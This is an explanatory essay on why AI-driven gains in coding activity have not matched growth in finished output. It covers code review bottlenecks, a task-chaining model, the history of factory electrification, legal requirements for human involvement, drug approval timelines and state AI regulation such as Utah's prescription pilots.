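People often try a new tool just as they start a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software, raised them by 23 percent. Busy periods can therefore explain only a small part of the 109 percent increase from interactive agents.

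The figures for releases are less reliable. They cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, about one in six of those who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they exclude anyone who finished a first program thanks to AI. Claude Code users made 29 percent more releases, but the estimated increases for two other tools, GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex, were close to zero. Releases also differ in size. A team that publishes an update every two weeks might put twice as much into each one without changing the count.

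The researchers estimated how strongly the stages depend on each other by fitting a chain of CES functions to the autocomplete figures. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human work. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks. At the fitted values, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4 percent if human work at the later stages stayed fixed. The fit uses only six figures, all for one tool, and assumes the same σ at every stage. If autocomplete also makes code longer without making it do more, the true σ is higher.

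Published apps show a similar pattern. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But in all three stores, each month's new releases together received no more downloads or ratings in their first three months than before.

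### Code review at a company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is merged when its changes become part of the project.) The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

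Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46 percent. Estimates of the average effect since adoption from other methods ranged from 14 to 42 percent, and those from the two strictest methods were not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual confidence level.

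The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers apparently did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
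| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, roughly matching the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

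Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from the first commit to the end of review. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The overall wait fell again only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

The company could reach its target because it was free to skip some human review. If the skipped reviews would have found few serious problems, human review was less essential than it seemed. If they would have found many, the company has put off some of the work of dealing with them. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to need a quick repair, after the researchers adjusted for how busy each developer was. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to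 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These measures would not detect a security hole that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to change in two years.

He and colleagues consider the gain an upper bound on what an average company should expect, because this company put no limit on spending for AI tools and many of its projects were new. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

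### Smaller gains and faster reviews elsewhere

Most other studies find smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6 percent. In a trial cited by He and colleagues, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. Another study they cite, of a public-sector organisation, found no significant change.

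*AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* (2026) reports a headline gain of 10 percent in a sample drawn from 400 companies, far below the doubling at the company He and colleagues studied. It appeared in the newsletter of DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. An interview in the same newsletter, *AI productivity gains*, cites a Microsoft study in which developers spent only about 14 percent of their time writing code. By Amdahl's formula, instant coding would then raise output by at most 16 percent. If the engineers at the company He and colleagues studied divided their time similarly, faster coding alone cannot explain their gain. AI must also have sped up other work, or the company must have cut back on some of it, as it did with human review.

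AI can shorten the review stage too. Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) describe a year in which 300 engineers at the online pharmacy 1mg used a system that wrote and reviewed code. The time to review a pull request fell by 31.8 percent. The company was evaluating its own system, and faster reviews do not show whether customers received more or better software. But the result suggests that review is a bottleneck AI can partly relieve.

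### Bottleneck, low-value work or slow adjustment

At least three things could explain why activity has grown so much more than finished output. A later step may be limiting output, the extra work may be worth little, or firms may need more time to turn that work into products.

The strongest evidence for a bottleneck comes from code review. Waiting times rose where reviewers still wrote comments, and the amount of careful review grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. But review cannot explain why use of new apps stayed flat, because those apps had already been published. Demirer and colleagues suggest that testing and improving an app until people want it may be the step that AI has not sped up.

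The app store data better fit the explanation that the extra work has low value. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. But if the number of new apps doubles while the share with fewer than ten ratings rises from 79 to 86 percent, the number that reach ten ratings still grows by a third. Some of those may serve their users better than the apps they replaced, even if total use does not change. Demirer and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the extra apps have not helped people find ones that suit them better.

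Extra output can be valuable even if it lowers average quality. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers still benefited from having more niche titles to choose from.

At the company with the doubling target, the extra work does not look trivial. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, pull requests for new features grew 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times. But He and colleagues sorted the pull requests mostly by title and could not tell whether customers used the features. They also could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

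Limited demand could produce the same gap even if the extra work were good and nothing delayed it. People have limited time for apps, just as the radiologists at iKang had a limited number of scans to read. The gain then appears as lower costs, which a count of finished products does not measure.

Some evidence also supports slow adjustment. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output was about 1.5 times its original level three months after a developer adopted AI and twice its original level after nine months. Bick and colleagues found that people who already use AI for some tasks are more likely to adopt it for others, so use may continue to spread. The app data cover barely a year of sales since coding agents appeared, and a good app can take longer than three months to become popular.

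It is less clear why the gains grow. He et al. link the growth to accumulated experience, but better models arrived during the same months and they could not separate the two. Demirer et al. looked at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. The effect of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the period studied, did not grow. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice. If so, the gap may not close unless AI keeps improving at the later stages. Autonomous agents already increase pull requests more than twice as much as they increase commits, because they can prepare the whole request themselves.

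The gap between activity and finished output will close only if finished output grows faster than activity. Researchers could check this by tracking developers who adopted agents in 2025 over several more years and comparing their commits with their releases and the number of people who use those releases. They would also need records of security incidents and repair costs to find out whether skipped reviews cause problems later.

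An experiment could separate the explanations more quickly. A large company could give randomly chosen teams enough extra reviewers and testers to clear their queues, then track how much customers use and pay for the new features. If review and testing are the bottleneck, those teams should soon deliver more features that customers value. If most of the extra code is worth little, the teams would release more features, but customers would hardly use them. If the company mainly needs time to adjust, the extra staff would make little difference at first, and the gap would narrow in all teams over the following years.

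## Redesigning production instead of replacing single tasks

The company that doubled its pull requests did so partly by letting many of them through without human review, so it changed the process as well as speeding up one step. Most models of bottleneck tasks leave out this kind of change because they take the list of tasks as given and vary only who or what does each one. If a firm can redesign its process to avoid the slow task, it doesn't need a machine that can do that task.

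In the CES function, dropping a task has the same effect as automating it perfectly, since its term disappears from the sum either way. In the earlier example with free movement of workers, a redesign that made 4 of the last 5 percent of tasks unnecessary would therefore raise output tenfold, even if machines could not do them.

### How factories switched to electricity

In a steam-driven factory, a single large engine powered every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked such factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines stood where the belts could reach them, even if another place would have suited the work better.

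Some factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which changed little besides the source of power. Others gave each group of machines a motor, and eventually every machine got its own, known as unit drive. Factories then no longer needed the shafts, so engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change to 1880–1930. He considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that factories got from the same capital and labour.

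The productivity gains from electricity took decades to arrive. Edison and Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and Edison's power stations in New York and London followed in 1881. David (1990) estimates that electricity supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated sharply only after the First World War, some 40 years after the first power stations. They attribute this to a new type of factory built around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and made labour more productive. The 1.3 percentage points that Aghion and Bunel report for Europe in the 1920s therefore probably came more from rebuilt factories than from the motor itself.

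The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb would call the motor that replaced the old engine a point solution, because a firm can adopt it without changing anything else. They call the rebuilt factory a system solution, because it pays off only if several parts of the operation change together. Forecasts that multiply the share of exposed tasks by the saving on each task mostly count point solutions.

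Like factories, the telephone company AT&T had to adapt much of the surrounding system when it replaced its operators with mechanical switches. Autor's lecture slides, *Skills, tasks, technologies* (2026), reproduce a chart by Feigenbaum and Gross of the many activities that had to change.

### Chains of steps without a person in between

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a single workflow. They assume that a product needs every step in a fixed order, so σ between steps is zero, the strictest form of the bottleneck assumption.

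A person can do a step by hand or use what the paper calls augmentation, where AI does the step and the person checks the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain. The person then checks only the last step, and the paper describes the earlier ones as automated.

AI succeeds at a step with probability *q*. If it fails, the worker tries again. When each attempt takes *t* hours of prompting and checking, an augmented step costs *t*/*q* hours on average. A chain succeeds only if all of its steps do, so it costs

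*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

where *t* is the time needed to prompt the chain and check its last step. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but saves a handover, at which a person would have to check the work so far or do the next step by hand.

Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose the steps take the following times, and AI can't do the first or the last:

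| Step | Hours by hand | Hours per attempt with AI | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the question | 3 | – | – |
| Fetch the data | 8 | 2 | 90% |
| Build the analysis | 2 | 2 | 81% |
| Draft the report | 6 | 1 | 90% |
| Present the findings | 3 | – | – |

The whole job takes 22 hours by hand. If the firm considers each step separately, it uses AI to fetch the data (2.2 hours) and draft the report (1.1 hours). The data scientist still builds the analysis, because using AI for it would take 2.5 hours instead of 2. The total is 11.3 hours.

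If AI does all three middle steps, it succeeds 66 percent of the time. The data scientist checks only the report, which takes 1.5 hours on average, and the total time falls to 7.5 hours. A person is better at the analysis, but doing it by hand would also mean checking the data first and handing the work back to AI afterward. In the paper's own three-step example, a chain cuts the cost from 35.4 to 15.6 even though people have the advantage at two of the steps.

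The model also explains why better AI can bring small gains for a while and then a large one. Suppose the success rate at fetching and drafting varies, and the success rate at the harder analysis is the square of that rate.

| Success rate at the easier steps | Total hours, each step considered separately | Total hours with a chain | Hours saved since the previous row by the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
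| 40% | 15.5 | 45.1 | – |
| 50% | 14.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 13.7 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 12.3 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 11.8 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 11.3 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

The firm switches to the chain at a success rate of about 62 percent. Just before that point, each improvement in AI saves less than the one before, so a manager might conclude that better models are no longer worth much. After the switch, each improvement helps at three steps. Firms in Gans and Goldfarb's model adopt machines in bundles for a related reason, but their gain comes from freeing the worker's time rather than from avoiding handovers.

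In this example, even perfect AI leaves 7 hours of work, 6 of which go to defining the question and presenting the findings. Those two tasks, at the start and end of the work, remain bottlenecks even though the chain has removed the handovers between the steps in the middle.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the cost is 28. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to about 24. An exposure score would be the same in both cases.

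### How long chains can get

In the model, checking a report takes the same time whether AI wrote only the report or also fetched the data. Checking would often take longer if AI did both, because a well-written report can hide a mistake in the data. In the example with 90 percent success rates, the chain would still be the better choice if an attempt took more than 1 hour, as long as it took less than 3.5. Two other assumptions are that the worker notices every failure and that another attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Neither holds if AI misreads a database the same way every time.

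Reliability becomes more important as chains get longer. For a 20-step chain to succeed nine times out of ten, AI has to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy, because extra data and computing power help less and less. They combined experiments on computer vision with a survey of 3,778 experts and estimated that individual firms could profitably automate only about 11 percent of the labour cost of the tasks exposed to computer vision. Most of that saving came from partial automation.

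In their calculations, the share is much higher when one AI service supplies the whole economy, because many customers then split the development costs. General-purpose language models are already close to this arrangement. A short chain doesn't need near-perfect accuracy if failures are easy to notice and retrying is cheap. Very long chains, and chains where a mistake could go unnoticed, are much harder to justify.

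### Three tests of the chaining model

If firms avoid handovers by using chains, AI use should cluster in neighbouring steps. To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues with data on actual use from Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. The US Department of Labor's database lists about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations but doesn't give their order, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. The October 2026 version of the paper also used business processes that practitioners had documented step by step, and the results again supported the researchers' model. The figures here come from an earlier version and rely on the language model's ordering.

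Tasks that people did with AI tended to be next to each other. Runs of these tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, noticeably longer than in 1,000 datasets where the researchers had shuffled the tasks within each occupation.

Occupations used AI less when their exposed tasks were scattered. Firefighting supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32 percent of them exposed, but AI did more of the work where the exposed tasks were closer together. For all occupations, the researchers calculated how many tasks would remain if every run of exposed tasks merged into one, as a share of the original number. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the share of tasks done with AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower at the same level of exposure. With a narrower definition of which tasks could merge, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

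The third test compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one immediately before or after. Using it for a task two places away made no difference.

All three results fit the model, but a simpler explanation is that neighbouring tasks often resemble each other, so AI that is good at one is often good at the next. Exposure scores correct for this only roughly. The conversation records don't show whether anyone gave Claude two tasks in a single request. Runs averaged 1.45 tasks, so most had only one, and the model predicts no unsupervised work in those. Anthropic published these records in 2025, so longer chains may be more common by now. None of the tests measured whether clustered AI use increased finished output.

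### Moving the boundaries between jobs

In the long run, a firm can also change which worker does which steps. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job's hourly wage reflects all the skills it requires, including those the worker isn't using at the moment. For example, a university pays a professor the full rate even for wiping the board, because finding someone cheaper to do it and interrupting the lecture would cost more than it saved.

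AI can change this calculation in either direction. If it takes over the skilled steps in a broad job, keeping the job in one piece becomes cheaper. If it makes handovers easier, splitting the job becomes cheaper. A redesign that saves money can also make a step slower, so it does not necessarily relieve a bottleneck in time. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a step that takes an expert 5 hours at a wage of 5, which costs 25. With AI that succeeds only one time in eight, a worker with a wage of 1 needs 8 hours, which costs 8. The firm would choose AI even though the step would take three hours longer.

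In Gans's model of job boundaries, the wage depends only on the most expert task in the job. Adding easier tasks means paying the expert wage for easier work, but splitting them off forces the next worker to reconstruct what the previous one did. Automation splits a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, but the job can become broader if running the machine takes knowledge that the jobholder already has. AI that only passes on context, for example by summarising a patient's file for the next nurse, could change job boundaries without automating anything.

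Gans also finds that gradual technical change noticeably moves tasks between occupations, but that redrawing the boundaries saves very little because firms had already put them where a small shift hardly changes costs. Abrupt reorganisations occur when interfaces become standardised or the number of different jobs changes. New job descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a firm has become much more productive.

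Redesign also makes AI's effect on pay harder to measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans notes that a skill with no influence on pay before AI can become the main influence afterwards. Studies that treat jobs as fixed could overestimate or underestimate the effect.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

In software, AI can do some kinds of rebuilding quickly. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has described a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days under one supervising engineer. (A port moves an existing program to a new language or system.) To read that much code in 11 days, the engineer would have needed to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, so most of the checking must have happened some other way.

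Bun already had a suite of automated tests, so after AI converted a piece of code, a computer could check whether the code still behaved as before. If it didn't, AI could try again. In the chaining model, this means each attempt takes almost no human time, so even a low success rate is acceptable. The new program also had to do what the old one did, so nobody had to ask customers what they wanted or negotiate with other departments, which is often the slow part of a software project.

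Most organisations can't test a redesigned process against the old one before they use it. A hospital that reorganises its admissions can't run 10,000 simulated patients through the new process overnight and compare the results with those of the old one. It has to try the new process on real patients, with staff who are still learning it. Even for software, tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A software port is also an unusually modest redesign, because it succeeds if users notice no difference. It may make later improvements easier, but someone still has to make them.

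Redesign can remove bottlenecks that no machine can handle yet, but redesigning production has bottlenecks too. In the chaining model, the firm knows how reliable AI is at every step and picks the best arrangement. A real firm has to find this out by trial and error, usually with help from the people whose jobs will change. The model also keeps the set of steps fixed, so it doesn't cover larger changes like the ones that made shafts and belts unnecessary. If AI can plan and test such changes as well as it ported Bun, the delay could be much shorter than the 40 years factories needed. But if people have to work out each new process on the job, the four premises of the bottleneck argument also apply to redesign.

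### Whether new firms redesign faster

New firms have an advantage because they have no old process to dismantle. The owner of a steam-powered factory had to write off usable buildings and equipment to get the full benefit of electric motors, while someone building a new factory did not. Similarly, a company founded around AI can avoid hiring for jobs that an established competitor would have to cut or redefine.

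Some evidence from 2026 suggests that knowing how to reorganise production matters in its own right. Demirer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which all the startups got the same AI tools and training, but only some of the founders learned how to reorganise production around AI. Demirer and colleagues interpret the results as support for the view that new technology pays off mainly when the organisation changes with it. The experiment compared startups with one another, so it can't show how far established firms lag behind.

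The data from He and colleagues come closer to comparing old and new, since AI seemed to help more in recent repositories than in older ones. But both kinds of repository belonged to the same company, and new code is easier to work on for reasons unrelated to how a firm organises its staff. Comparing successful AI-first companies with their older competitors would also be misleading, because startups whose redesign failed have often closed and dropped out of the data.

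## Laws and approvals that require a human or take fixed time

A firm that redesigns its production can drop almost any step except those the law requires. An airline built around AI still has to put two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, and a drug company built around AI still has to test a new drug on patients before selling it. A mandated human role, like the pilots', keeps a task with people however well machines could do it, which limits how much the economy can produce. An approval procedure, like the one for drugs, adds a wait between an invention and its use, and faster work before the application does not shorten that wait.

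### What the person has to do

Laws that require a person differ greatly in how much work they require. The most demanding come first in the table.

| Rule | What a person must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large airliners in the US and the EU | Fly as the second pilot | In force |
| Therapy in Illinois | Conduct the sessions | In force since August 2025 |
| Health insurance in California | Decide each refusal on medical grounds | In force since January 2025 |
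| Firing and discipline in California | Confirm the software's output from records or other evidence | Starts in July 2027 |
| Automated decisions in the EU (GDPR, Article 22) | Review a decision if the affected person asks | In force since 2018 |
| High-risk AI in the EU (AI Act, Article 14) | Monitor the system and be able to stop it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | Eventually, check at least 10 percent of cases | One-year trial since October 2026 |

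The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and whether a single pilot could eventually fly the whole route. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks of both for the agency. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the project's conclusion that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently show that one pilot is as safe as two. Current cockpits lack, among other things, ways to monitor the pilot's health and manage the workload. EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

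The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* regulates AI in therapy task by task. AI may schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes, though the client must consent if it works from a recorded or transcribed session. It may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. It may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists must therefore still conduct the conversation, which takes up most of a session. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so some clients may use them as a cheaper substitute, as Baumol's concert audiences did with recordings.

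The Californian insurance law lets software approve a treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change one on medical grounds. How much work this takes depends on how carefully the professional reviews each case, and a review that takes a second or two is hardly a bottleneck. In 2023, before the law existed, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 refusals.

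California's new rule on dismissals is meant to prevent this kind of rubber-stamping. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the output, for example by checking personnel files or interviewing witnesses. If that person can't corroborate it, the employer is not allowed to use it, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another law signed the same day bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

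The European rules require less human work than their wording might suggest. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the affected person ask for human intervention, so its staff may deal only with those who complain. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, but it generally does not require a person to decide each case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December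 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Lawyers who use AI to draft court filings are still responsible for errors, so they have to check the work. American states bar people without a licence from practising law, though they define practice differently, and a lawyer who signs a court filing in a federal case vouches for having checked it. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. California has now also banned lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

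People can easily underestimate how much less time it takes to check work, or a sample of it, than to do it. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to renew a prescription and two minutes to check a renewal that AI has prepared. The doctor can handle 12 renewals an hour alone, 30 when checking each one and 300 when checking one in ten. All three keep a "human in the loop", as regulators often put it, but the third takes a twenty-fifth as much of the doctor's time per renewal as the first.

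### How much sooner a drug arrives if discovery takes no time

Drug approval is the clearest case of a procedure that takes time however fast the earlier steps are. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives average stage lengths, from a study by Paul and others, that add up to 13.5 years. Discovery takes 4.5 years, and preclinical testing in the laboratory and on animals takes one year. The three phases of human trials take 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years, and another 1.5 years pass between submission to the regulator and launch.

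| Change | Years from start to launch | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 1 |
| Review and launch take no time | 12 | 1.1 |
| Discovery takes no time | 9 | 1.5 |
| Discovery and preclinical tests take no time | 8 | 1.7 |

Instant discovery brings the drug forward by 4.5 years, but patients still wait nine. The wait is longer with more recent trial data. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs in 2011–2020 took about 10.5 years from the first phase to approval, including 3.6 years for Phase II and 3.3 for Phase III. Adding the same 5.5 years for earlier work gives a total of 16 years, and cutting 4.5 years from that makes the process only 1.4 times faster.

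Most of the remaining time goes to trials rather than regulatory review. Faster reviews have not shortened the overall process. *Applying Pre Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies*, published in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that average US review times fell by almost two months between 2014 and 2018 while clinical phases grew longer. The law is not responsible for all the time that trials take, because a company with no legal duty to test its drug would still have to persuade doctors and insurers that it works.

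The law decides how much evidence is enough, which strongly affects how long a drug takes to develop. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, studied 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first human trial to approval was 8.3 years. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, took about 3 years less than comparable drugs (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). The fastest, the lung cancer drug osimertinib, took 984 days. Priority review, which only speeds up the FDA's reading of the application, saved about 103 days.

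If accelerated approval really saves three years, changing the rules of evidence would save two thirds as much time as making drug discovery instant. Doing both would cut development from 13.5 years to 6. The three-year estimate may be too high, because accelerated approval goes to drugs for serious diseases with few treatments, and those drugs might have moved quickly anyway.

The pandemic produced a much more extreme case when American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020, less than eight months after its first human trial began. Late-stage vaccine trials alone usually take around three years. The companies ran phases in parallel, governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the result, and infections were so common that the main trial soon had enough cases to compare. Most diseases aren't common enough for trials to gather cases that quickly, but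 running phases in parallel and funding manufacturing early depend on money and rules.

Discovery can also mean much more than the search for a molecule. *Timelines of translational science* measures from the start of research on the underlying technology, and finds a median of 29 years to the first clinical trials and 36 years to the first approved drug. Clinical development took a median of 8 years. If AI made all the earlier science instant, the first drug would arrive almost three decades sooner and the whole process would be about 4.5 times faster. This longer timeline is the better measure for judging AI scientists, while the 4.5-year stage is better for software that designs molecules.

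A fixed waiting time affects growth differently from a mandated human role. If AI doubled the number of good drug candidates from 2027 onwards, and hospitals could run twice as many trials, the number of new drugs would also double about eight or nine years later. The economy would face that delay only once. But the delay repeats when each generation of products depends on what people learned from the last. If each generation takes 13.5 years, researchers complete four in 54 years, and instant discovery would raise that only to six because the fixed wait would remain.

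### Waiting for a grid connection

AI needs electricity, so delays in connecting new power plants to the grid can slow down AI itself. In the United States, a power plant developer must apply for a grid connection and wait while engineers study the plant's effect on the network and the upgrades required. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2024 that the typical project completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from application to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. A developer who used AI to design a solar farm faster would still have to go through the same process.

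Faster design could even lengthen the wait. According to the same laboratory, only about 14 percent of the capacity in applications filed between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023, because developers abandon most applications. If AI makes applications cheaper to prepare, engineers may have to study more projects that nobody will build. In 2023, the federal energy regulator told grid operators to study projects in groups and favour those that are ready to proceed, which should help.

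Much of the wait is for studies that, unlike drug trials, are calculations, and AI could do many of them. Building the new lines and transformers would still take years. Data centres need large amounts of electricity, so these delays are directly relevant to Restrepo's assumption that compute grows without limit. Some data-centre companies avoid the queue by burning gas on site, which costs more and usually needs its own permits.

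### Whether governments keep such rules

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation may delay AI's effects but is unlikely to block explosive growth. They say laws that keep AI out of courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision create an artificial bottleneck. They argue that a government that kept such rules would give up an enormous gain in output and perhaps military strength. The rules would also have to hold across most of the world for decades to prevent explosive growth, even as better algorithms and hardware keep making capable systems cheaper to train and harder to police. They expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

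Their historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Workers left illegally, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Parliament repealed it.

This example is about who can obtain a technology, and it transfers poorly to rules about how people use one. A smuggler could hide a blueprint, but an airline can't hide that it flies with one pilot. Cheaper training doesn't free a hospital from a rule that its doctors must approve every treatment. These rules mostly end when a government changes them, so the useful evidence is about when governments do that.

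Driverless taxis fit Erdil and Besiroglu's account fairly well. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars in December 2016, the company moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. California allowed tests with nobody in the car from 2018, and in August 2023 it let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock, over the city's objections. Two months later it suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept its permission and expanded. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024, backed by the truckers' union, that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. Competition between states worked here, but ordinary paid service began more than six years after Uber left California.

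Utah has moved faster with prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. The agreement holds as long as Doctronic keeps to a contract with safety terms. In the first phase, a doctor authorises every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Without the doctors, about 6 or 7 percent of all requests would have led to a renewal that a doctor would not have approved. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

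The profession objected strongly. The head of the Utah Medical Licensing Board told reporters that its members had learned of the programme from the news, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. In a letter, the board recommended suspending the programme immediately and warned that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Utah removed two drugs from the list and continued the programme.

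On 5 October Utah announced three more trials, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One of them lets an app from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne creams. Doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, check those for the next 400 afterwards, and then review a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. To move to the next phase, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 percent of the time and must never miss a patient who should not get the drug. Doctronic's 91 percent is below that threshold, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

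Other states are following Utah. The Insider, citing the Associated Press, reports similar waivers in Texas and Wyoming and bills in Iowa and Idaho that would formally license medical AI. Many of these measures are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a non-profit founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this kind of competition between jurisdictions, and here an organised lobby is encouraging it. But a state can waive only its own rules. Federal law still requires a prescription for these drugs and gives the FDA authority over medical devices, and Utah's agreements do not protect the companies from lawsuits.

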